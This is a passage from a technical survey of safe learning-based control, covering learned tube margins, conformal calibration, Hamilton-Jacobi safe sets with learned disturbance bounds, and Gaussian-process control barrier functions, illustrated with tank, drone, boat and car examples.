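Most of the error bounds so far need an assumption that data cannot confirm, such as the RKHS norm limit B for a Gaussian process or a limit on the size of the matrices for a linear model. A designer can avoid such assumptions by running the system, recording how far it strays from the predictions, and choosing a margin that covers most of the recorded errors. If the tank's level stayed within 12 centimetres of the plan in 95 of 100 recorded runs, a margin of 12 centimetres should be enough about 95% of the time, as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones. That condition is hard to meet, because adding the margin changes how the controller acts.

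### Neural networks that predict a quantile of the error

Errors usually depend on what the controller is doing, so a single margin for all plans is wasteful. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020), in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, train a neural network to predict the width of the tube at the next step from its current width, the planned state, the planned action and the time. If y is a recorded error and r the predicted width, training minimises the check loss, which is

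α(y − r) if y > r, and (1 − α)(r − y) if y ≤ r.

With α = 0.95, the training loss for an error one millimetre outside the tube is 19 times the loss for an error one millimetre inside it. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded errors lie outside the tube. Widening it by 1 millimetre lowers the total loss by 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 for the errors outside and raises it by 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 for those inside, so training widens the tube. With 5 errors outside, both changes are 4.75 and the width stops changing. The network therefore learns the 95% quantile without assuming that the errors are Gaussian.

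The proof assumes independent samples and a network that minimises the average loss over all possible data, but training uses a finite set. Where data are scarce, Fan and colleagues widen the tube using an extra network output that increases away from the training data, and they set the strength of this effect by hand. They also state that the planning problem stays feasible at every later step, but their proof of this requires the measured error to lie inside the predicted tube, which happens only with probability α at each step. With α = 0.95 and independent errors, the error has about a 64% chance of leaving the tube at least once in 20 steps, and the old plan may then no longer be feasible.

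Fan and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. On a system with six states, a tube centred on the planned path was quite large, because the real path was consistently offset from the plan. They got a much closer fit by also learning the average offset and centring the tube on the shifted path. The learned 95% tubes were slightly narrower than a bound calculated from the known noise, which they attribute to a lack of worst-case noise sequences in the training data. But the calculated bound assumes that the noise stays at its 95% limit in the worst direction at every step, which happens much less often than one time in 20. A correct 95% tube should be narrower than this bound, so the gap does not show that the learned tube was too small.

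Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Tube MPC*, applied the idea to ARCHER, a real one-legged hopping robot. They trained the network on 409,600 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, about 95 days of hopping, with α = 0.9. Their network also receives a history of recent tracking errors, because an error of 10 centimetres that is growing calls for a wider tube than one that is shrinking. (The printed formula for their loss swaps the two weights, which would produce the 10% quantile, but the reported coverage matches the correct version.)

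The tubes contained at least 90% of the errors in held-out runs, regardless of history length. Tubes based on short histories achieved this coverage on average, but along part of a square path they were mostly too wide, and the robot's error still exceeded them in one of the three predictions shown. Longer histories fixed most of these problems, with little further gain beyond about 25 steps.

A tube that depends on the plan lets the controller slow down only where it needs precision. In a test with a narrow gap, a fixed tube based on errors at speeds up to 0.2 metres per second left no way through. Limiting the speed to 0.04 metres per second shrank the fixed tube enough, but the trip took 40 seconds. With the learned tube, the robot moved fast in the open, slowed in the gap and finished in 20 seconds. Trials on the real robot showed the same pattern. Compton and colleagues say the main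 limitation is that their random training paths differ from the planner's own paths.

### Split conformal prediction

A trained network gives no exact statement about how often a new error will exceed its tube. Split conformal prediction does, and it works with any model. The designer

1. trains the model on one part of the data and freezes it,
2. runs the model on n new cases and records the error in each,
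3. sorts these calibration errors from smallest to largest, and
4. uses the error of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin, where α is the allowed rate of misses.

With 100 calibration errors and a 5% target, 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the margin is the 96th smallest error. The count is 101 because the next error is ranked with the 100 calibration errors. If the 101 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. It is then no larger than the 96th calibration error with probability at least 96/101, or 95.05%. The 95th would guarantee only 94.06%. With fewer than 19 calibration errors, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so the margin is infinite.

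Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. A poor model therefore produces a large margin but not an invalid one.

The 95% is an average over calibration sets and new cases, so the coverage from a particular calibration set can be lower. If 100 teams each collected 100 independent errors and applied the rule, on average about 44 would have margins that miss more than 5% of future errors, and two or three would have margins that miss more than 10%. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that holds for the calibration set at hand with confidence 1 − δ. It replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For a 5% target and δ = 0.05, this needs at least 600 calibration errors.

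The 95% is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower in some states. Suppose 96% of the tank's cases occur near its usual height, where the model is accurate, and 4% near an overflow pipe, where the model is badly wrong. A 95% margin can then cover every case near the usual height and none near the pipe. A uniform Gaussian-process bound would cover both regions if its assumptions hold.

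A controller needs margins for a whole plan, and the errors at successive steps of one run depend on each other. The designer can treat each run as one case and record its largest error over all steps, which gives a single margin that covers the entire path. Alternatively, the designer can set a separate margin for each prediction step. These margins are smaller for the near future, but each margin covers only its own step.

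### Margins for a building's temperature

In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) calibrated one margin per step for a controller that heats a simulated apartment building. The controller had to keep eight zones between 19 and 24 °C while using electricity when it was cheap. In differentiable predictive control, a neural network chooses the thermostat settings, and training adjusts the network by running its choices through a learned model of the building.

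With 99% coverage, the margins for predictions 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead were 1.17, 1.73, 2.09 and 2.35 °C. The temperature predicted an hour ahead therefore had to stay between 21.35 and 21.65 °C. The table shows the results for a cold week in January, with settings chosen to push the controllers towards the limits. Violations are in degree-hours, so one zone that is 2 °C too cold for 3 hours counts as 6.

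| Controller | Bill without margin | Bill with margin | Violations without margin | Violations with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive control that optimises at every step | €222.65 | €229.21 | 15.3 | 0.09 |
| Neural policy, building model trained first | €196.83 | €246.80 | 55.4 | 0 |
| Neural policy and building model trained together | €199.65 | €248.66 | 277.1 | 0 |

The margins removed nearly all violations, but the bills of the two neural policies rose by about 25%. The online optimiser's bill rose by only 2.9%, but its average computing time rose from 2.4 to 12 seconds per decision. The neural policies took less than a millisecond.

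Prediction errors grow with the length of the plan, and a margin above 2.5 °C leaves no allowed temperature. Xu and colleagues trained the policy and model together under 80 settings. The tightened limits left an allowed range at every step in 76 settings for one-hour plans, 35 for 90-minute plans, and 4 for two-hour plans. Putting more weight on accurate multi-step prediction during training helped. When they trained the model first, purely for prediction, an allowed range remained in every setting.

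They also computed a lower bound on the probability that the building stays within its limits over the next 15 minutes. They took the share of test scenarios in which all eight predicted temperatures meet the tightened limits, then subtracted an allowance for the finite number of scenarios and 1% for conformal misses. For one-hour plans, the median bound was 81.4% when they trained the policy and model together. When they trained the model first, the bound never exceeded 0.3%, even though that type of controller had no violations in the January test. Because only scenarios that meet the tightened limits count, a controller that often uses part of its margin gets a low bound even if the real temperatures stay within the actual limits.

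### When the margin changes the errors

The building's calibration errors came from recorded thermostat settings, not from those that the new policy would choose. Xu and colleagues assume that these errors are exchangeable with the errors under the new policy. They generally are not, because the margin changes the controller's actions, which affect the errors. Suppose the tank's calibration errors come from gentle pumping. They are small, so the margin is small and the controller can plan more aggressive pumping, which causes larger errors. Recalibrating on those errors gives a larger margin, which brings back gentle pumping and small errors.

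#### Calibrating on the worst plan

A designer can break this cycle by calibrating on every plan the controller might choose. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) does this for robots that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each calibration case is a planning problem with its own obstacles, start and goal. Its score is the largest distance between the predicted and real paths over all plans that solve the problem according to the model. Any plan that meets the tightened limits also meets the original ones, so the score already covers it. The margin is therefore valid for whichever plan the tightened planner returns.

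The guarantee does not strictly cover the experiments, which used 10 sampled plans per problem because executing every possible plan is impossible. With 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, the share of real paths that stayed within the margin exceeded the target at every level from 30% to 90%. For a simulated quadrotor with a neural-network model and random noise, the share of returned plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% at the 30% target to 100% at the 90% target. The gap between these success rates and the targets suggests that the margins were larger than necessary. Planning without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems.

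The probability is an average over planning problems, so a robot that always works in one cramped warehouse could fail far more often than the target allows. The average also includes problems the planner cannot solve, and the planner solves fewer problems as the margin grows. If it solved only half, a 10% failure rate over all problems would allow failures in 20% of the solved ones.

#### Updating the margin in small steps

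People react to a robot, which makes the problem worse. If a car passes closer to pedestrians because its margin is small, they may swerve more than any pedestrian in the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a margin known to be safe, run the plan many times, measure the quantile q of the errors, and then set

next margin = q + β × (change in the plan).

Here β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's actions. The change in the plan depends on the next margin, so the method also assumes a limit on how strongly the plan responds to the margin. The product of the two limits is κ. If the current margin r is at least q and κ is below 1, the smallest safe next margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With a margin of 2 metres, a measured quantile of 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 metres. Reducing the margin to 1 metre would ignore the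 pedestrian's response to the new plan.

The test simulated a car and a pedestrian, with a 90% coverage target and 1,000 runs per update. The prediction model deliberately left out the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. With the method, the margin settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. When the margin was recalibrated without the β term, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early rounds, then recovered. A margin of about 0.54 that was never recalibrated also had almost no coverage.

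In a second test with six quadcopters, the margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, but every method, including those without the correction, avoided all collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so this test provides little evidence about safety. The test also used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3.

The method needs a value for β, which limits how strongly people can react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that designers can estimate it from data, but the proof assumes a true upper limit, so the method again relies on an unverifiable assumption about an unknown function. The confidence level also applies to each update separately. With δ = 0.05, the failure probabilities of 20 updates add up to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about all 20 together.

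### Calibration for a changed environment

Prediction errors can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as heavier traffic. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to generate prediction errors for a given traffic condition. While driving, the controller measures the condition, generates calibration errors to match it, and computes a conformal margin from them. Because the generated errors differ slightly from real ones, the controller adds a correction that depends on the distance between the two distributions.

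In their simulation, a car shared a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, and the measured condition was how fast those agents moved sideways. They trained the diffusion model on five shifted environments and tested it on those and five others, with a coverage target of 90%. When the car committed to one plan at the start, a margin calibrated in the original environment led to frequent safety violations. Margins from generated errors without the correction also led to some violations. With the correction, coverage met the target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even for the margins with poor coverage, so a low collision rate alone does not show that a margin is valid.

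Rahaman and colleagues estimate the size of the correction from a few real runs in the new environment or, if there are none, from similar environments. They acknowledge that it cannot be known without any prior information. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, each planning step took under 0.5 seconds, compared with 42 milliseconds for the optimisation alone, but the simulation's control step was only 0.125 seconds. They leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

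### Learning the margin from violations

The designer can also choose margins by observing how often each one leads to a violation, without measuring prediction errors. This avoids the feedback problem, because the observations come from the system running with that margin. Capone and colleagues treat the choice as a regression problem, where the inputs are the margins, one for each constraint at each planned step, and the output is whether the constraints held. A Gaussian process estimates the probability that the constraints hold for every combination of margins, and the method picks the smallest margins for which this probability is high enough.

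For example, suppose the tank is allowed to exceed its limit 5% of the time. If a margin of 15 centimetres led to violations on 1% of steps and a margin of 8 centimetres led to violations on 9%, the regression would give a margin between the two. The controller relaxes the tightened limits whenever it cannot find a feasible plan.

This method needs neither an exact model nor the noise distribution, but the system must settle into steady long-run behaviour for any fixed margins. It guarantees the long-run share of steps on which the constraints hold, not that they hold at any particular step. With enough data, that share reaches the target up to an arbitrarily small shortfall, with high probability. In numerical experiments, the method met its chance constraints with little slack and had a lower average cost than three established methods. Online conformal methods, including some for safe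 optimisation, also adjust a margin as results arrive and guarantee an average over time.

A method can learn from violations only if some occur. That may be acceptable for a building that is occasionally half a degree too cold, but not for a drone flying near people.

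## Hamilton-Jacobi safe sets with learned disturbance bounds

The predictive controllers described so far check one plan at a time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes, before the system starts, all the states from which some controller can respect the limits forever, against every disturbance within a stated bound. A learner can act freely inside this safe set, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. The disturbance bound acts as a margin because it determines the size of the set, and designers can learn it from data.

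### A game against the disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen et al., 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. The controller chooses actions to keep the system within its limits, and an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances from the allowed set to push it out. At each instant, the opponent sees the controller's action before responding. Real wind does not respond to a drone's motors, but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for whatever the drone does. A controller that can beat the opponent is therefore safe in every allowed wind.

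Let l(x) be negative when state x breaks a limit and zero or positive otherwise. For a drone that must not hit the floor, l can be its height. The value V(x) is the lowest l ever gets, starting from x, if both players play optimally. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose the drone's motors can give it a net upward acceleration of at most 4 m/s², and the disturbance can reduce this by up to 1.5 m/s². In the worst case, the drone slows its fall at 2.5 m/s². If it is falling at 2 m/s, it needs 2²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.8 metres to stop. At a height of 1 metre its value is 0.2, because the controller can guarantee that the drone never drops below 0.2 metres. At 0.7 metres the value is −0.1, and no controller can guarantee that the drone avoids the floor.

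Most systems have no such formula, so a computer stores V on a grid of states and works backwards in time. It starts with V = l, which is correct when no time remains, and solves

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the slope of V, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. The controller picks the action u to maximize this rate, and the opponent picks the disturbance d to minimize it. The first term keeps V from exceeding the current value of l. The computation ends when another step back in time no longer changes V inside the safe set.

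*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) uses the result to supervise an arbitrary learning algorithm. Where V(x) > 0, the system applies the learner's action unchanged. Otherwise, the safety controller applies the action that attains the maximum in the equation's max-min. If the disturbance stays within its bound, the system never leaves the safe set, whatever the learner does inside it. Unlike classical tubes, the method does not need a linear model or a fixed feedback gain, and its safe set is the largest from which any controller could guarantee safety under the same bound.

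### How the disturbance bound sets the margin

Repeating the drone calculation for other bounds gives the lowest safe height at each falling speed.

| Disturbance bound | Falling at 1 m/s | Falling at 2 m/s | Falling at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 m | 0.50 m | 1.13 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.17 m | 0.67 m | 1.50 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 1.80 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 0.25 m | 1.00 m | 2.25 m |
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 4.50 m |

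The margin is the difference from the first row. For a bound of 1.5 m/s², it is about 0.08 metres at the lowest speed and 0.68 metres at the highest. Above a bound of 4 m/s², no state is safe because the motors cannot counteract the worst disturbance.

For any system, widening the disturbance range can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it, because a controller that can keep the system inside a set against every disturbance in the wider range can also do so against those in the narrower one.

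Fisac and colleagues also proved that the bound only has to be correct on one level set of V, provided that the level is at least zero and the system starts on the safe side of it. Suppose the bound is wrong near the floor but correct at every state with V = 0.2. If the safety controller takes over at V = 0.2 instead of V = 0, V never falls below 0.2, so the drone never reaches the states near the floor where the bound is wrong.

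### Learning the bound from flight data

Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as an unknown function d(x) of the state. As with the tank's leak, they measure it by subtracting the predicted motion from the observed motion. They fit a separate Gaussian process to each component of the disturbance, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ at every state. The disturbance set at a state is then a box, made of one interval of ±zσ around the prediction for each of the n components, with

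z = √2 · erf⁻¹(p^(1/n)).

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, and p is the probability with which the box should contain the disturbance. For all n intervals to hold together with probability p, each must hold with probability p^(1/n). For p = 0.95, z is 1.96 with one component, about 2.24 with two and about 2.63 with six.

The box contains the disturbance at any single state with probability p, but safety requires this to hold at every state on a level set. If the disturbances at 25 points on a level set were independent, a 95% box would contain all of them only 28% of the time. Disturbances at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the probability is higher than that, but p alone does not determine it.

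Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, widen the confidence set until it holds at all states and actions at once. They fit a Gaussian process to the full dynamics, so they need no prior model of the system. They then draw 1,000 functions from it and record each one's largest deviation from the prediction on the grid, in standard deviations. For 90% confidence, they use the 901st smallest of these deviations as the scaling factor. Split conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument, but here the sample comes from the fitted model, so the guarantee holds only if the true system is a plausible draw from the Gaussian process.

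In Oh and colleagues' first test, on a simulated system with two state variables, the scaling factor was 4.73, whereas 2.15 would have been enough at a single state. With the factor of 4.73, the safe set covered 74.6% of the true one. A second way of choosing the factor, which also covers the states between grid points, gave a factor of 6.45 and a safe set that covered 63.0%. An earlier method, which uses one limit on how quickly the dynamics can change, covered 51.3%, even though they computed that limit from the true dynamics. They drew the test system from the Gaussian process itself, so the assumption was correct, and picked it from three draws for visual clarity.

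In a second test, the system was a random polynomial. The learned safe set covered 92.4% of the true safe set with a smooth kernel and 57.0% with a rougher one, compared with 11.4% for the earlier method. All the learned sets lay inside the true set. Both tests used measurements without noise.

### Checking the bound during flight

Even a bound that holds at every state can fail if conditions change after the designer collects the data. Fisac and colleagues therefore keep checking the bound while the system runs. Solving the game again can take seconds or minutes, but adding a few measurements to a Gaussian process is much faster. Between recomputations, the controller keeps the same safe set and updates the probability that the set is still valid.

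The global version of the check computes the probability that the disturbance bounds hold everywhere on at least one level set between V = 0 and the current value. If this probability falls to a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even deep inside the safe set. The calculation has to represent each level set by a finite number of points, and the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 points jointly. They therefore suggest evaluating each level set separately, with about 25 points on each, and using the highest probability. Twenty-five points may describe a curve in two dimensions reasonably well, but they leave large gaps on a surface in four or more dimensions.

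The local version checks only the current state. Suppose the Gaussian process predicted a disturbance of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the prediction to 0.8 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the disturbance lies in the old interval drops from 95% to 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety controller would act. A threshold close to 95% would trigger it after small deviations, while a low one might let the system go too far into a region where the model is wrong.

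The local check is fast enough to run on the drone's computer, but its guarantee is weaker. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the safe action will keep V from falling at that moment, and does not cover the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues call it a useful heuristic.

### The quadrotor experiments

In tests of the method, real quadrotors had to follow a changing target height between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The safety analysis used a simple model with two state variables, height and vertical speed.

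In the first flight, the learning algorithm started with all its parameters at zero, so it first let the drone fall. The disturbance bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s². When the drone reached the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The safety controller kept intervening until, after about 40 seconds, the learning algorithm made the drone climb towards its target. After 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target, and it never crashed. The interventions slowed the learning, because this type of algorithm learns only from the results of its own actions.

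In the second flight, the drone learned the bound as it flew. After 10 seconds it replaced the initial bound of ±1.5 m/s² with one from the Gaussian process and computed a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds. This set was too large because it was based on so little data. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the learned interval, and the local check stopped it from descending. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the drone resumed its task without further interventions of this kind.

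The third experiment compared flights with and without the check. The bound was ±2 m/s², and the drone did not recompute its safe set. After about 45 seconds, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards from the floor. Keeping the drone level in this wind used some of its control authority, which disturbed its vertical motion. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the drone detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of that region for the rest of the flight.

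The paper shows one flight of each kind, so it gives no failure rate. The fan's effect also grew gradually towards the floor, so the drone could detect the change before it became dangerous. A sudden gust at low height would give no such warning.

### Updating the safe set quickly

Solving the game on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 50 grid points per variable, a model with two variables has 2,500 points, and one with ten has about 10¹⁷. At a millisecond per point, the ten-variable model would take about 3 million years to solve. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at six state variables.

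In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) made updates feasible for a simulated drone with ten state variables. Near hover, the drone's motion splits into three systems that can be solved separately, two with four variables and one with two. Updating all three after a change in the disturbance bound took 3.1 hours. Starting from the old value function instead of from l reduced this to 22 minutes, and solving first on a coarse grid reduced it to 2 minutes. In a full simulated flight, with other programs running, an update took 3.4 minutes on average. The split gives exact results only for systems with a suitable structure.

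While it waits for an update, the drone stays inside a smaller level set of the old value function, where the measured disturbances still fit the bound. In a simulation with a fan, the drone retreated, then computed a new set from the new data. The new set accounted for the wind pushing the drone up, away from the floor, so it could fly low again. An unfamiliar disturbance triggers the retreat even if it is harmless.

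Starting from the old value function can help even when it saves little time. In a ten-variable drone example from *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), every intermediate result was already a safe approximation, so the drone could have used it before the computation finished. When the computation starts from scratch, not every intermediate result is safe.

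#### Sets computed in advance

*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) avoids recomputation by computing safe sets for many disturbance bounds in advance. The controller looks up the set that matches current conditions. However, each set is computed for a bound that stays constant. In the table above, a drone at a height of 0.7 metres and falling at 2 m/s is safe under a bound of 1.0 m/s². If the wind strengthens as the drone descends and the bound rises to 1.5 m/s², the drone is outside the new safe set.

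Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, measured how serious this problem is by simulating a drone flying between buildings, where the wind was strongest near the ground. Their own method assumes the wind will keep strengthening at the rate the drone has recently measured. The drone must always be able to reach a fallback region, such as the open sky above the buildings, before the wind could reach its maximum. If the wind disturbance is 0.5, rises by 0.3 per second and cannot exceed 2, the drone has 5 seconds to get there. The table gives results from 50 runs per method.

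| Safe set | Runs with a violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between constant bounds, grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Maximum bound everywhere, grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Bound that grows over time, grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Switches between constant bounds, neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Bound that grows over time, neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

With the maximum bound everywhere, the drone often stayed in its starting region. Assuming a growing bound made it much safer than switching did, and better at reaching its goals. The guarantee would require the highest possible rate of change, but Tonkens and colleagues consider that too cautious and use the measured rate. In tests on small real drones, with artificial disturbances added to the position measurements, the drones crashed in four of five flights with switching and in none with their method.

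The last two rows use neural networks instead of grids, which makes the method practical for models with more variables. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the extra violations under the growing bound to errors in the learned value function. Many of these violations occurred in places without wind. According to Ganai and colleagues, researchers have trained such networks on states with up to 112 dimensions, but the usual training method discounts the future and so does not compute exactly the same value function.

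Some newer methods try to restore part of the guarantee or avoid the grid. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) trains a network to produce safe sets for new obstacle layouts, then uses statistical tests to find the largest part of each set that can be certified at a chosen safety level. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) predicts a drone's disturbance bounds from its recent history and computes safe sets with zonotopes, simple symmetrical shapes that take little computation to update. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses one network as the controller and another as the opponent in a game inside a learned model of the environment, and calibrates the disturbance set from data.

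## Control barrier functions with learned error margins

Most of the computation in Hamilton-Jacobi methods goes into finding a safe set. With a control barrier function, the designer instead writes a function h that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe, and the controller checks one inequality at each instant. The inequality limits how fast h may fall and includes a learned error bound as a margin.

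### The barrier condition

Suppose a small boat must not drift past a line at x = 1 metre. Its speed is ẋ = u + d, where u is the speed the motor provides and d is the current. The distance to the line, h = 1 − x, can serve as the barrier function. The barrier condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and the designer chooses α > 0. With α = 1 per second, the boat may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 metres away, but only at 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 metres away. At the line it may not approach at all, so it never crosses.

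For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate ḣ equals ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, which is linear in the action. A filter can therefore find the allowed action closest to a learner's proposal by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. This takes much less computation than a predictive filter's search for a whole backup plan.

The function h is a valid barrier function only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition. If the current can be stronger than the motor, 1 − x fails this test, and the boat can reach a position where no action can keep it safe. The designer has to rule this out in advance.

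### Subtracting the error bound

Let μ(x) be a learned estimate of an unknown part of the motion and e(x) its error bound, such as βσ(x) from a Gaussian process. The robust barrier condition requires the inequality to hold for the worst error within the bound:

∇h·(f(x) + μ(x) + g(x)u) − |∇h| e(x) ≥ −αh.

If the boat's model estimates the current as 0.1 ± 0.3 m/s, the worst case is 0.4 m/s and the filter allows u ≤ (1 − x) − 0.4. A learner that always heads for the line then gets u = 0.6 − x. If the true current is 0.1 m/s, the boat moves at 0.7 − x and settles at 0.7 metres, so the margin has moved the limit by 0.3/α. The table shows where the boat settles for other currents.

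| True current | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.70 m | 0.90 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.10 m | 1.03 m |

A larger α brings the boat closer to the line and reduces the overshoot when the current exceeds the bound, as in the last row. But it permits a faster approach, which is dangerous if the controller reacts slowly. With α = 3 and an update every half second, the boat could travel 1.5 times the remaining distance before the next update.

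Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) split the margin in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, keeping part of it in the barrier condition and using the rest to shrink the safe set. A parameter ε sets the split, and they argue that a larger ε makes the filter's program easier to solve but the safe set smaller. For the boat, the two parts are 1/ε and 0.3²ε/4, which add up to at least 0.3 for every fixed ε, so the split has no benefit there.

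The barrier function can also allow for the model error. In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) search for a function that is valid for every model within the error bound. If they find one, the system avoids the unsafe region for all time with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and ε is the failure probability of each variable's error bound. With two variables and ε = 0.01, this probability is at least 98%. The method uses the largest error bound anywhere in the state space, so one poorly explored region widens the margin everywhere. It also needs a finite set of actions, and the search may never end.

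### When the error depends on the action

The boat's margin is the same for every action because only the current is uncertain. If the motor's strength is uncertain too, a stronger action brings a larger error. Suppose the motor delivers the commanded speed on average, with an error of up to s per unit, independent of the error in the current. When the boat reverses at a commanded speed p, the predicted retreat is p − 0.1 and the margin is √(0.3² + s²p²). At the line, the filter needs

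√(0.3² + s²p²) ≤ p − 0.1.

With s = 0 the boat must reverse at at least 0.4 m/s, and with s = 0.5 at at least 0.49 m/s. With s = 1.2 there is no solution, because each extra unit of reverse thrust adds more uncertainty than predicted retreat. The filter then has no allowed action anywhere within 0.27 metres of the line.

In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021), a Gaussian process learns the error in ḣ directly. This is a single number, whereas the full dynamics have one output for each state variable. The error has the form a(x) + b(x)u, and a kernel with the same structure gives a prediction that is linear in u and a variance that is quadratic in u. The standard deviation is then the length of a vector that depends linearly on u, so the robust condition becomes

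‖Qu + r‖ ≤ wu + v,

where Q and r come from the uncertainty, w is the predicted effect of the action on h, and v collects the terms without u. A constraint of this kind defines a second-order cone, and the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic one. Such programs are still convex.

A quadratic program with one barrier condition always has a solution if the action affects h and has no upper limit, but a cone program may not. Castañeda and colleagues prove exactly when a cone program has a solution. One exists if, in some direction, the predicted effect of a stronger action grows faster than the margin, which for the boat means s < 1. Otherwise, a solution exists only if v is large enough relative to the uncertainty, as when the boat is far from the line. The controller can check these conditions before it solves the program, but they apply only to the current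 state, so they don't ensure recursive feasibility.

#### The cruise-control simulations

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 m/s, following another car travelling at 14 m/s. The following car had to keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its speed. The controller's model used half the true mass and half the true rolling resistance, and without a correction the car violated the distance limit after about 7 seconds.

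They used data from this failed run to fit the first Gaussian process, then ran the robust filter until its program had no solution, added the new data and started again. The program always became infeasible before the car became unsafe. After 7 episodes and 189 data points, the run finished without interruption, and the filter performed almost as well as one that knew the true model. Solving the program took 7.4 milliseconds on average.

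The failed first run was harmless in simulation, but a real car would need another source of initial data. The theorem's scaling factor β is also very large. With 189 data points and a 5% failure probability, it exceeds 400 times the square root of the information gain. The paper does not report the β used in the simulation, which may have been much smaller.

#### Limits that the action affects indirectly

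The barrier condition doesn't work directly if the limit is a fixed distance of 30 metres. The action u changes the car's acceleration, but ḣ depends only on the two cars' speeds, so u does not appear in it. Designers instead define a second function, h₂ = ḣ + kh with a constant k > 0, and apply the barrier condition to h₂. Control theorists call this a high-order barrier function.

Model errors now enter at each stage of the construction. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) proves that these errors combine into a weighted sum if and only if the allowed rate of decrease at each stage is proportional to the function, as in αh. One Gaussian process can then learn the sum, and the filter remains a cone program.

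They simulated the 30-metre limit with a model that used a quarter of the true mass and overestimated the front car's speed by 2 m/s. The uncorrected filter broke the limit, but the corrected one kept to it after learning from 119 samples. In a second simulation, a car's suspension had to keep the body from rising more than 6 centimetres on a rough road. The true masses, stiffnesses and damping values were all 2.25 times those in the model. Only the corrected filter stayed within the limit, this time with 174 samples. Both this paper and the one by Castañeda and colleagues assume that a barrier function designed for the wrong model is also valid for the real system.

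### Collecting data before the filter runs out of actions

A simulation can stop when the filter has no allowed action, but a moving car can't. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, let the controller take a measurement just before this would happen. They consider systems with one action, whose effect g(x) is unknown but positive, and monitor the ratio

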